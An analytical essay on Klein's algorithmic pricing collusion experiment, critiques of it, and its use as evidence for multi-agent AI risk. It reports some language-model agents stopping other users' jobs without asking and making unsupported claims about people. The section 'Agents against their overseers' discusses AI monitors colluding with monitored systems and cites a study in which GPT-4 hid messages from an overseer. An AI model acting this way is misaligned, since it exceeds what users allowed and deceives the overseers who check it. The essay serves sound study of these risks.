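# Timo Klein's algorithmic collusion experiment as evidence about multi-agent AI

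## What Klein's experiment did and found

Algorithmic collusion occurs when competing sellers let software set their prices and the software keeps those prices above the level that competition would produce. Economists call such prices supracompetitive. *The risks of using algorithms in business* (2020), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, lists four ways this can happen. Sellers who have already made an illegal deal can use software to carry it out, as online poster sellers did in a case that American and British authorities brought in 2015 and 2016. Rivals can buy their pricing from the same supplier, which then coordinates them. A seller can run software designed to avoid price wars, without any agreement with its rivals. Or programs that learn by trial and error can learn to set high prices because those prices are profitable, even though nobody instructed them to cooperate.

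Timo Klein, a competition economist at Oxera and Utrecht University, was a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam when he tested whether programs can teach themselves to collude. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2018), he put two pricing programs in a simulated market, programmed each to maximise its own profit, and gave them no way to communicate. In most runs, their prices ended up well above the competitive level. The RAND Journal of Economics published the article in 2021. Writers on AI safety have since cited it as evidence that AI agents run by separate owners can jointly cause a harm that none of the owners asked for.

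### The coordination problem

Competition law mostly targets communication between rivals. Tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high without communicating or agreeing to do so, has the same economic effect but is generally legal. The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke worried that learning programs would come to collude this way on their own. They imagined two neural networks meeting one Nash equilibrium online and forming a silent friendship within milliseconds. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The economists Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis replied in 2017 that the networks would instead meet a continuum of equilibria and "react and say 'huh?'", a line Klein quotes in *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion* (2020).

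Sellers who compete repeatedly can sustain many different prices by punishing whoever undercuts. A high price holds only if both sellers aim for the same one. Software may well be quicker than people at spotting a price cut and retaliating, but while that helps sellers enforce a shared price, it doesn't help them settle on one. Kühn and Tadelis drew on laboratory experiments with human players and concluded that settling on a price realistically takes some form of illegal communication.

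### Two sellers taking turns

Klein borrowed his market from a 1988 model by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Two sellers offer the same good and have no costs. Each chooses a price from a fixed grid between 0 and 1, which in the main version has seven prices spaced 1/6 apart. The first seller sets its price in odd periods and the second in even periods, so each price lasts two periods. If the lower of the two prices is p, buyers want 1 − p units, and the cheaper seller supplies all of them. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the market. A monopolist would charge 1/2, sell half a unit and earn 0.25. Two sellers who both charge 1/2 therefore earn 0.125 each per period, which is the most they can jointly earn.

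Each program's only input about the market is the rival's current price. It has no record of earlier prices and no formula for demand. Klein had the sellers take turns because he thought it very unlikely that competing programs would reprice at exactly the same moment. Emilio Calvano and colleagues, whose parallel experiment appeared in 2020, had both sellers price simultaneously. With turn-taking, a seller's low price is still in place when the rival's turn comes, so the rival can retaliate against undercutting without a record of earlier prices.

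Whether a high price lasts depends on how the other seller responds to a cut. Suppose both sellers charge 1/2, so each earns 0.125 per period, and each values next period's profit at 0.95 times this period's (the discount factor, δ). If neither changes its price, each seller's discounted total profit is 0.125 / (1 − 0.95) = 2.5. If the first seller cuts to 1/3, it takes the whole market and earns 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222. If the second seller stayed at 1/2, the first would earn 0.222 again in the next period and could then go back to 1/2. Its discounted total would be about 2.69, so it would gain by cutting.

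Suppose instead that the second seller answers with 1/6. The first seller now sells nothing, even after it returns to 1/2 on its next turn, because the rival is still at 1/6. Then the rival returns to 1/2, and from the third period after the cut both earn 0.125 again. The first seller's total is 0.222 + 0.95³ × 2.5, or about 2.37, so it would have done better to leave its price alone. This strategy is an illustration and doesn't come from Klein's runs, but it has the structure he was looking for. Economists call it a reward-punishment strategy, in which a seller keeps its price high while its rival does and cuts it for a time if the rival undercuts.

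### How the programs learn

Nobody gave the programs that strategy. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. On the grid of sixths the table has 49 cells, one for each of seven own prices against each of seven rival prices. After a program has set price p against rival price s, and the rival has answered with s′, the program updates one cell:

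$$Q(p,s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(p,s) + \alpha\,\big[\pi(p,s) + \delta\,\pi(p,s') + \delta^2 \max_{p'} Q(p',s')\big]$$

Here π is the profit in a single period. The bracket adds the profit right after the move, the profit in the next period once the rival has moved, and the best value the table currently gives for the position two periods on, when the program moves again. The step size α sets how far new experience overrides the old estimate, and Klein used 0.3. All cells start at zero. If a program's first experience of cutting from 1/2 to 1/3 is the one in the example above, it earns 0.222 and then nothing. The rest of the table is still zero, so the cell moves from 0 to 0.3 × 0.222 = 0.067. The estimate reflects the profit lost in the price war only later, once the cells for a rival price of 1/6 are no longer zero.

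A program that always picked the best-looking price would never learn how the other prices perform, so both programs start by choosing every price at random. The chance of a random price then falls steadily, to 0.1% halfway through a run and 0.0001% at the end. Over a run of 500,000 periods, the two programs together make roughly 36,000 random moves, nearly all of them in the first half.

Klein's evidence consists of simulations because he could not have derived the result from theory. Under mild conditions, a single Q-learner facing an opponent with a fixed strategy converges on the best reply. That convergence is no longer guaranteed with two Q-learners, because each one's best reply shifts as the other learns.

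### Where the prices settled

Judging whether a price is collusive requires a competitive price to compare it with, and in this market the choice is not obvious. Klein used an Edgeworth price cycle, a pattern analysed by Maskin and Tirole in which the sellers undercut each other in small steps until the price hits a floor, then one of them raises it steeply and the undercutting starts again. With prices set in steps of 1/6, the most competitive cycle runs 2/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0. Joint profit over those five periods is 0, 0.25, 0.222, 0.139 and 0. The first figure is 0 because the seller that jumps to 2/3 sells nothing while its rival is still at 0. Dividing the sum by five periods and two sellers gives a benchmark profit of 0.0611 per seller per period.

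A run counts as a collusive equilibrium if profits end above that benchmark and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. To check for a Nash equilibrium, Klein froze one program's table, computed the best possible reply to it, and compared that reply with what the other program had learnt. He then swapped the programs and repeated the check.

In the November 2020 revision of the paper, Klein reports 1,000 runs of 500,000 periods each. Of these, 667 ended in a collusive equilibrium with a fixed market price, and 241 of those 667 were at the joint-profit maximum. In 230 of the 1,000 runs, one program ended up earning less than the other.

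That leaves 426 collusive equilibria short of the maximum, which Klein does not break down by price. In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda (2026) reran the baseline 1,000 times with the published article's settings and sorted the runs by outcome. Of these, 252 settled at the monopoly price of 1/2, close to Klein's 241. The largest group, 420 runs, settled at or very near 1/3, where each seller earns 0.111. Another 33 settled at 2/3, which is too high to maximize the sellers' profits. The remaining 295 kept cycling, with an average profit of 0.094.

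The most common outcome is worse for buyers than competition, but better for them than what a well-run cartel would choose. I think this partly answers Kühn and Tadelis.

The programs did settle on one outcome out of many without communicating, which Kühn and Tadelis had doubted. But the procedure doesn't steer them towards any particular outcome. Siegieda notes that where a run ends depends on the random early phase, after which the programs lock into an outcome.

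The benchmark of 0.0611 can count a competitive outcome as collusive. If two sellers both charge 1/6, one step above cost, they are in an ordinary competitive equilibrium, but each earns 0.069, which is above the benchmark. This hardly matters in practice if Siegieda's runs are a guide, because the average price in the group around 1/3 is 0.330, so only a handful of those runs could have been at 1/6.

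Klein also varied the settings, and the most informative was the discount factor, the weight a program puts on future profit. Programs with a low discount factor consistently learnt the competitive outcome. Profits rose with the discount factor until learning broke down at values very close to 1. This fits the reward-punishment account, since the threat of a price war only restrains a seller that values later profits. But the share of runs ending in a Nash equilibrium fell as the discount factor rose, so some of the extra profit may come from programs that had learnt less well. Letting the programs also condition on their own last price raised profits moderately, but learning was slower and fewer runs reached equilibrium.

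### Forcing a price cut

High prices alone do not show that the programs punish price cuts, so Klein used a forced-deviation test, as Calvano and colleagues had done. In each of the 241 runs that had reached the joint-profit maximum, he made one of the two trained programs cut its price once and observed how the other responded. The cut set off a downward spiral in prices, but within a few periods the price was back at the monopoly level. The program that made the cut gained for one period and lost overall. In each run, the price fell for several periods and then jumped straight back up, so the punishment was in effect one turn of an Edgeworth cycle. The recovery looks gradual when averaged across runs because they recovered at different times.

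Klein had picked runs that were already Nash equilibria, in which, by definition, neither program can gain by deviating. The deviating program's loss was therefore certain before he ran the test. The test showed how the loss happens, with the rival's price dropping in response and later recovering.

A rival's price drop after a forced cut is consistent with punishment, but a program that reacts in much the same way to any unfamiliar price would also produce it. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested 1,024 trained pairs in the simultaneous-pricing market. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs after a forced cut, and in 960 after a forced rise to the monopoly price.

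### More prices to choose from

A grid of seven prices is very coarse. When Klein used 24 intervals instead of six, almost no runs ended in a Nash equilibrium. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but Edgeworth price cycles, in which many small cuts are followed by one large increase, replaced the fixed prices.

In Maskin and Tirole's theory, the sellers randomise over who raises the price back up, since each would prefer the other to do it. Q-learning settles on one price for each situation and cannot learn to randomise. In Klein's cycles, the same firm always bears the cost of raising the price, while the other undercuts it and earns about as much as it would in a perfect cartel, or more. The undercutting firm is playing a best reply, but the firm that keeps raising the price could earn more by changing its strategy.

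By Klein's definition, then, these runs are not collusive equilibria, although buyers still pay too much. Klein is more careful about this in the abstract of the journal version, *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), than in the working paper's, writing that the programs converge to collusive equilibria "when the set of discrete prices is limited". It is hard to tell how much of the change is due to the grid itself, because the finer grid also reduced the training each cell received. A grid of 24 intervals means a table of 625 cells instead of 49, and Klein's longest runs lasted 500,000 periods in both cases, so each cell got about a thirteenth as much training.

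### Klein's own reading

Klein calls the experiment a proof of concept. He thinks it unlikely that any firm prices purely by Q-learning, because the method needs a great many periods of experimentation, and in a real market each bad price costs money. The method may also have to learn again whenever a competitor enters or leaves, or costs or demand shift, and it isn't guaranteed to reach any particular outcome. Klein adds in a footnote that human players did at least as well as his programs in a laboratory version of the same turn-taking market, run by Kasper Leufkens and Ronald Peeters.

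Klein expected the practical obstacles to shrink. A firm could train its program offline in a simulated market before using it on customers, or build in a model of demand so that the program need not learn every cell of a table from scratch. In his 2020 policy article, Klein wrote that immediate concern about autonomous collusion would be "overblown", but added that such collusion is not, in principle, science fiction. To sceptics who pointed out that there were hardly any cases, he replied that a lack of proof does not show that collusion is absent, and that tacit collusion is difficult to document.

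Klein's main policy idea follows from the forced-deviation test. Cartel law looks for communication because the collusive strategy is normally in managers' heads, where courts can't inspect it, and because high prices can have innocent causes. But Klein argues that authorities could audit a pricing program directly by feeding it a rival's price cut and seeing how it responds. He also wanted them to investigate how firms use pricing software, citing a study of German petrol stations as early evidence of harm. How much an audit could prove depends on the test, and the forced price rises suggest that an auditor should try more than a single price cut.

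He also suggested restricting the programs' inputs. In his market, autonomous collusion would disappear if firms had to update their prices simultaneously and could not condition on past prices, because a program would have no rival price to react to and so could not punish. Banning the use of competitors' prices altogether would have the same effect there. Klein was wary of generalising from this, because programs that maximise only the current period's profit can end up charging more when they ignore their rivals. He also asked how much efficiency would be lost under such rules.

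*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) gives another reason to be wary of the timing rule. It reports simulations in which the programs' price updates can be more or less synchronized. When the programs based their prices on a rival's average price since their own last update, collusion was very sensitive to updates falling out of step. It was much more robust when they used the rival's current price, as Klein's programs do. The paper concludes that regulators should target the kind of information the programs receive.

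## The case that it shows how separate AI agents can cause joint harm

Klein wrote for economists and competition authorities. AI safety researchers ask more broadly whether a group of AI agents can do damage even when each agent serves its own user faithfully. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that it can in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They sort the failures by whether the agents' goals coincide and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

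Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. The report describes an experiment with two language models, one trained on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and one on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap, where some could do better without making the others worse off. Overfishing a shared lake is an example. Collusion is cooperation among agents in a setting, such as a market, where everyone else would prefer them to compete.

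Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The word usually implies secrecy and often a broken law, but they doubt that these features carry over to software. Existing law may not cover what the systems do, and it may be hard to say that basic systems such as trading algorithms intend to collude. Each of Klein's programs, for example, is a table of 49 numbers with a rule for updating them, and nothing in the table represents an agreement or the rival's aims. The wider definition covers such programs if what they do counts as cooperation, which some economists dispute.

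### What the report takes from Klein

Hammond and colleagues use Klein to support only modest claims. They list him among the sources of "empirical" evidence that pricing and trading algorithms may sometimes learn to collude. They also cite him, with Calvano and colleagues, for the finding that independent reinforcement learners can learn to collude in simple settings. (Reinforcement learning is the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning.) They concede that the vast majority of work on AI collusion is either speculative or limited to simple settings. They cite Calvano and colleagues, among others, but not Klein, for the more alarming idea that groups of agents could develop dangerous goals or capabilities that no single agent has.

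"Empirical" is somewhat too strong a word for Klein's evidence, which comes from simulations in a market he specified himself. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), instead lists Klein with the theory, experiments and simulations that have supported concern about algorithmic collusion. It puts real-world studies in a separate group and notes that the field has no overall consensus. In AI safety, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites Klein, along with Calvano and colleagues, for the claim that independent Q-learners can reach supracompetitive prices without explicit communication, depending on timing and on what the programs can observe.

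### From two sellers to a general argument

In a passage headed "Alignment is Not Enough", Hammond and colleagues write that even capable, aligned agents "may end up producing arbitrarily disastrous outcomes" together. The passage doesn't cite Klein, but his experiment can serve as a small example of the reasoning. Each agent does what its owner told it to do, and the agents don't communicate, yet people outside the group are harmed. Checking each agent separately is therefore not enough to show that the group is safe.

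Klein's programs did what he told them to do, at least in the runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium, where each program's strategy was a best reply to the other's. The runs with 24 price intervals are weaker examples of this, because the seller that kept raising the price could have done better.

The case also depends on what "aligned" means. Hammond and colleagues call a system aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of whoever it works for. They note that some writers also require the system's actions to be good. By that stricter standard, a program that pursues only profit was never aligned, and Klein's result would be an ordinary case of a bad objective with bad effects. But Klein's two programs were told to maximise profit, as any competitive seller does, and that objective is usually harmless when sellers compete.

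Klein's programs did not communicate in the sense that they had no message channel, but each could see the other's price, and a low price in response to a price cut carries information. Hammond and colleagues note in a footnote that two systems' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through explicit communication. Klein's programs also shared a learning rule. His experiment therefore supports the claim that agents can coordinate through their ordinary actions, as long as they can observe each other's actions.

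Buyers' losses can be calculated from Klein's demand curve, under which buyers want 1 − p units at price p. Consumer surplus, the difference between what goods are worth to buyers and what buyers pay, is then (1 − p)²/2. Over the five periods of Klein's competitive price cycle, buyers pay 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0, so their surplus averages 0.339 per period. It is 0.222 at a constant price of 1/3, the most common outcome when Siegieda reran the experiment, and 0.125 at the monopoly price.

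Most of this loss goes to the sellers as profit. When pricing moves from the cycle to a constant 1/3, buyers lose 0.117 per period and the sellers' joint profit rises by 0.100. At the monopoly price, buyers lose 0.214 and sellers gain 0.128, and nobody receives the remaining 0.086.

The conclusion about checking agents one at a time is only partly right. Hammond and colleagues object that developers test AI systems in isolation, and Klein's experiment shows what such a test can miss. A Q-learner does what its owner wants when it faces a fixed rival, but harm arises when two Q-learners learn against each other.

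But an auditor can learn something from one trained program, as Klein's forced-deviation test showed. The economists Clark and Ershov (2023) suggest a similar check in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, in which authorities run pricing software through simulated scenarios and flag any program that punishes a rival's price cut in order to keep prices high. The test must include a rival, but not necessarily the rival's actual software.

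Hammond and colleagues expect more capable AI to solve many miscoordination problems, since agents with the same goal have every reason to use better communication to coordinate. They warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because those problems come from the agents' incentives. Klein's experiment offers little evidence on this, since giving the programs more information had mixed results.

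### When the agents' own users lose

High prices hurt buyers but benefit the sellers who own the programs. A single program that set both sellers' prices would charge the monopoly price, so buyers are better off with two separate programs, even if these partly collude. "Alignment is Not Enough" is mainly about agents that fail to reach outcomes their own users would all prefer, and Klein's collusive runs are poor evidence of such failures.

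Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this directly in *Worse Together*. They compared a coordinator, one agent serving every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users had different goals but drew on one shared resource. The experiment covered 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five frontier models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, usually with 20 runs per scenario for each arrangement. Only some of the teams could exchange messages.

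In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of AI usage that is too small for all their jobs, and the score is the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best achievable. In another, four programmers want their changes merged into a shared codebase before a deadline that not all of them can meet. In the third, a fully booked clinic has to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments, and a case counts as a success only if the clinic also rebooks the displaced patient. The coordinator did better than the teams that could exchange messages in all three:

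| Environment | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Teams without messages reached only 7% and 2% on the shared budget. The teams seem to have scored low there partly because nobody took charge. As teams with messaging grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every team size.

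In the fourth environment, personal assistants place a group food order or book shared lodging, and one user has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams with messaging. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it, but the message had reached that agent's working context in time in only 47–67% of those runs. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% in reruns without the block.

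These results are much better evidence than Klein's that users can lose out when each has a separate agent. They are weaker evidence that the agents were all doing their jobs properly. In 58% of the Opus 5 teams' runs in the personal-assistant environment, Opus 5, used as a judge, found that an agent had made an unsupported claim about a person. In the shared-budget environment, some GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without asking. Several failures also had simple fixes. In the clinic, adding three instructions raised the Opus 5 teams to 95.3%, above the coordinator.

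Paliskara and colleagues cite Hammond and colleagues on the dangers of miscoordination and conflict, but not Klein. Klein's programs coordinated without messages, while Paliskara and colleagues' teams of language models collapsed in two of the four environments when they didn't communicate. But Klein's programs had 500,000 periods to adapt to one another, and the language models had no comparable training together.

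### Agents against their overseers

Hammond and colleagues also worry about collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other. Several proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on one system to monitor or challenge another, and these proposals fail if the two cooperate.

Klein's result provides little evidence about whether an AI monitor would collude with the system it monitors. His market had no overseer, so the programs had nothing to conceal and no penalty to avoid. Each program also profited directly from high prices. A monitor rewarded for catching another system's mistakes has no such reason to cooperate with it, unless the monitor's designers got the reward wrong.

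For covert cooperation, the report cites experiments on steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. In one, by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

Hammond and colleagues mention Eric Drexler's argument that developers can readily prevent collusion by restricting the agents' communication channels, training data, objectives and so on. Klein's programs had no channel for messages, so his experiment suggests that cutting off messages may fail if the agents can still see and respond to each other's actions over many rounds.

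### German petrol stations

Alongside Klein's simulations, Hammond and colleagues cite a study of real prices, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). Learning-based pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from how stations set prices.

Clark and Ershov, two of the study's four authors, explain the method in their 2023 article. The researchers tracked how many times a day each station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to changes in the crude oil price and the local weather. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted abruptly within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017. Friberg's *Pricing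 Algorithms* uses direct information on which algorithms Swedish stations used between 2021 and 2023. Only a handful used AI, but they changed prices far more often once they adopted it, which gives some support to the German study's use of price-change frequency as a sign of adoption.

Stations that buy such software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that headquarters backed it, and estimated the effect of the adoption that resulted from this backing.

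In the 2020 working paper, Assad and co-authors found that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In two-station markets, margins did not change if only one station adopted and rose by 28% if both did. Hammond and colleagues quote both percentages but omit that the 28% applies only where both stations had adopted.

The 2024 journal version reports the same pattern, now for markets with two or three stations, but its abstract gives no percentages. When the article was forthcoming, Clark and Ershov reported an average increase of roughly 15%, and of almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a webinar by Ershov, gives 30% for small markets with full adoption, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

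The pattern suggests that the programs affect competition, because if the software were only better at predicting demand or at charging different customers different prices, a station without rivals should benefit too. Clark and Ershov also report that where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. That resembles the punishment in Klein's market, although an ordinary competitor would also match a price cut.

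Hammond and colleagues say the results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. Clark and Ershov are more cautious, writing that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, also rates the working paper's evidence for collusion only a "weak positive", though it notes that margins did not rise until some time after adoption, which points to learning.

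The researchers never saw the algorithms, so they could not tell whether rival stations used the same software. If the stations did, the supplier may have coordinated their prices, and the German data would provide little evidence about whether separately run programs learn to collude on their own.

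## The case that the result is an artefact of the set-up

The German data leave open whether separate programs learn to collude on their own, so the evidence that they do comes mainly from simulations. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) argues that the simulations don't establish this either. It mainly criticises a parallel experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). But it says its findings also apply to other papers that rely on similar Q-learning, and it lists Klein's among the related studies.

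Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learners set prices simultaneously, each choosing from 15 possible prices. Each program was given both sellers' previous prices, so its table had 3,375 cells. The programs typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make over competition. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and prices returned to their old level within about five to seven periods. Calvano and colleagues don't regard high prices alone as proof of collusion. They also look for a reward-punishment strategy, because without one the programs may have failed to find their best price, and firms would soon drop programs that failed in this way.

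### A market with two prices

Fifteen prices allow far too many strategies to list, so den Boer and colleagues reduced the market to two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price. A program that responds only to the last pair of prices then has 16 possible strategies, so two sellers have 256 pairs of strategies between them, few enough to check one by one. Each seller earns 0.338 per period if both charge the monopoly price and 0.223 if both charge the competitive price. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 0.368 and leaves the rival with 0.118.

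There are only three equilibria, and in each one both programs use the same strategy. Under "all defect", they always charge the low price. Under "grim trigger", they charge the high price until one of them cuts it, then charge the low price for good. Under "win-stay, lose-shift", they charge the high price if their last prices matched and the low price if they differed, so a cut leads to one period of low prices and then a return to the high price. Den Boer and colleagues count the last two as collusive.

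Neither collusive equilibrium exists while the programs are still experimenting heavily. A program profits from not cutting its price only if its rival's next price depends on that choice, and a rival that picks prices at random doesn't react. Grim trigger becomes an equilibrium after 6,633 periods, when the chance of a random price has fallen to about 52%, and win-stay, lose-shift becomes one after 12,308 periods, when the chance is about 29%. By then most programs have learnt to charge the low price. They can discover that a shared high price is profitable only if both happen to try it in the same period. The probability of that is about 2% at period 12,308 and less than 0.01% by period 40,000.

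Of 1,000 simulated pairs of sellers, about 43% ended in a collusive equilibrium (41% in win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4% in grim trigger). Another 3.6% settled on the low price, and 53% ended with strategies that were not an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, which means many of the high prices came from pairs outside the collusive equilibria.

Klein checked for equilibrium himself, and two-thirds of his seven-price runs passed. Passing is also evidence of deterrence, because a seller in his market would gain by undercutting a shared price of 1/2 or 1/3 if its rival never reacted. Where undercutting doesn't pay, the rival's reaction must be the reason. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso got a much worse result with simultaneous pricing. They computed best replies for their 1,024 trained pairs, and in all but one pair, at least one program could gain by changing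 its strategy. The best deviation raised profit by 17.5% on average. But Klein's programs almost never passed when he gave them 24 price steps, so his check answers this objection only for the seven-price grid.

### What a forced price cut can show

Den Boer and colleagues also built a pair of strategies that passes the forced-deviation test without being collusive. Both sellers start at the high price, and the tester forces the first seller to cut its price. In the next period both charge the low price, and then both return to the high one, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. The cut is unprofitable for the first seller if its discount factor is above 0.27.

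The first seller, however, never reacts when its rival undercuts it, so the second seller could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338. A test that cuts only the first seller's price doesn't reveal this. Klein's best-reply check would have revealed it, because he applied it to both sellers. Every run in which he forced a price cut had already passed that check.

### Collusion or failed learning

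Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin ran a similar experiment in a market modelled on energy storage. According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada and Lambin suggest that too little exploration is one cause of what they call "seemingly collusive outcomes". The two-price model gives this explanation little support. The share of pairs in a collusive equilibrium rose from 46% to 55% when exploration faded a hundred times more slowly, and fell to 16% when it faded ten times faster.

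Klein's programs explored plenty on the coarse grid. Each made about 370 random tries per cell of its table, although mostly while its rival was also pricing at random. Too little exploration more plausibly explains the missed equilibria on the finer grid.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, point to a different flaw in how the programs learn. Klein's programs update only the value of the price they charged. A seller at 1/2 whose rival charges 1/3 learns that 1/2 earned nothing, but not that 1/6 would have earned 0.139. Asker and colleagues found that programs that learn only from the prices they charge can end up close to the monopoly price, while programs that also calculate what other prices would have earned can end up at competitive prices.

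Pakes (2023) limits the competitive result to programs that give no weight to future profit. The programs in Klein's main runs do consider future profit. But his short-sighted programs learnt competitive prices even though they too learnt only from their own choices. That suggests that something other than this restriction on learning caused his high prices. It doesn't show what far-sighted programs would do if they could learn from prices they hadn't charged. To do so, they would have to guess how the rival would have responded to those prices.

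Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to Asker and colleagues in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), tracing the disagreement to how the programs explore. They argued that programs that explore at random, as theirs and Klein's do, learn genuinely collusive strategies. In *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023), they acknowledged that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design, and they called this spurious collusion. By this standard, Klein's equilibrium runs look genuine, but his price cycles don't, because one of the two sellers could do better with a different strategy.

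### Half a million periods

The objection about time is harder for Klein to answer. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1% to its discounted profit. Calvano and colleagues' programs took at least 400,000 periods to settle, although they began raising prices much earlier. In the first 165 periods, the programs chose almost every price at random. They still earned more than competitive profits, but only because most of the 15 available prices were above the competitive price. On a grid centred on the competitive price, random pricing earns 22% less than competitive pricing.

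The same arithmetic counts against Klein's result. Two sellers who pick at random from his seven prices earn 0.069 each per period, more than his competitive benchmark of 0.061. At his discount factor, profits after period 135 carry less than 0.1% of the total weight, but his runs lasted 500,000 periods.

This calculation assumes that the firm is as impatient as its program, but a firm that reprices every minute barely discounts from one period to the next. Klein notes that learning fails when the program's discount factor is very close to 1, so such a firm may have to give its program a lower one than its own. Den Boer and colleagues reply that if a firm has to fine-tune the settings until collusion pays, it can hardly say that the program learnt to collude autonomously.

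The calendar time required is a problem whether periods are short or long. If a period lasts a minute, 500,000 periods take just under a year, and if it lasts a day, they take about 1,370 years. However, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that newer methods based on neural networks reached collusive strategies sooner than Q-learning, though only in a subset of runs.

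### Why would a firm choose this program?

Both experiments gave the two sellers the same learning method and settings and started them at the same time. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that this much synchronization "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement". Calvano and colleagues' programs even began with table values whose calculation required knowing the firm's profits at every pair of prices, which the programs were supposed to discover.

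Klein's set-up is less open to this criticism. His tables start at zero, and he got similar results when he varied the step size of one program and held the other's fixed. But he never paired Q-learning with a different method or let one seller start late. Differences between sellers' software don't always help buyers, since *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds support for the view that asymmetric pricing technology can increase collusion.

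A firm might also do better with another program. Den Boer and colleagues tried Exp3, a standard method that shifts towards whichever prices have earned most and keeps no record of the rival's prices. They measured discounted profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a seller earned:

| Seller's program | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
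|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

Exp3 is the better choice whatever the rival uses, so a firm that picks its software independently has no reason to pick Q-learning. This is a fair point about which software firms would adopt, but it is weaker evidence about programs that have finished learning. The comparison covers profits from only the first 84,516 periods, and even at the end of them the Q-learner was still early in its learning, choosing about 71% of its prices at random.

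Klein's best-reply check shows that, in his equilibrium runs, no program of any kind could do better against the trained rival if the rival had stopped learning. But firms choose their software before training, and the check does not cover that choice.

Den Boer and colleagues believe that someone could build an effective colluding program. It would need one part that looks for a collusive price, another that competes, and a mechanism that switches between them based on the rival's behaviour. They also object to the word "autonomous", because a program only does what its code makes it do. Yet they accept that a well-meaning programmer could unintentionally write code that leads to collusion, which is enough for the safety argument.

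### Training before use

Den Boer and colleagues doubt that training in a simulated market, as suggested by Klein and by Calvano and colleagues, would spare firms the long learning phase. The rules of a board game are known in advance, but a firm can only learn what its customers will pay by selling to them.

The collusion may also depend on which rival a program trained with. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn trained pairs of programs and then moved them to new rivals or to markets with different parameters. Collusion consistently broke down, because each program had fitted its strategy too closely to its training partner. When Calvano and colleagues had earlier re-paired trained programs and let them go on learning, the extra profit fell from 85% of the cartel's to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. When Lopes de Moraes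 and De Losso gave programs a new partner and switched learning off, the average premium over the competitive price fell by 80%.

Klein evaluated only programs that had trained together. His programs would probably have trouble with new partners too, because separate runs settle on different prices. Going by the outcomes in Siegieda's rerun, two programs from different runs would have learnt the same fixed price only about a quarter of the time. They might still find a common price when paired, but neither would have trained against the other's reactions.

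Eschenbaum and colleagues did make collusion carry over in some markets by letting each program see only its own last price. The program then has to learn a simpler pattern that doesn't depend on a particular rival. Each firm can train its program alone, but the firms must have coordinated parts of the design, which again raises the suspicion of an agreement.

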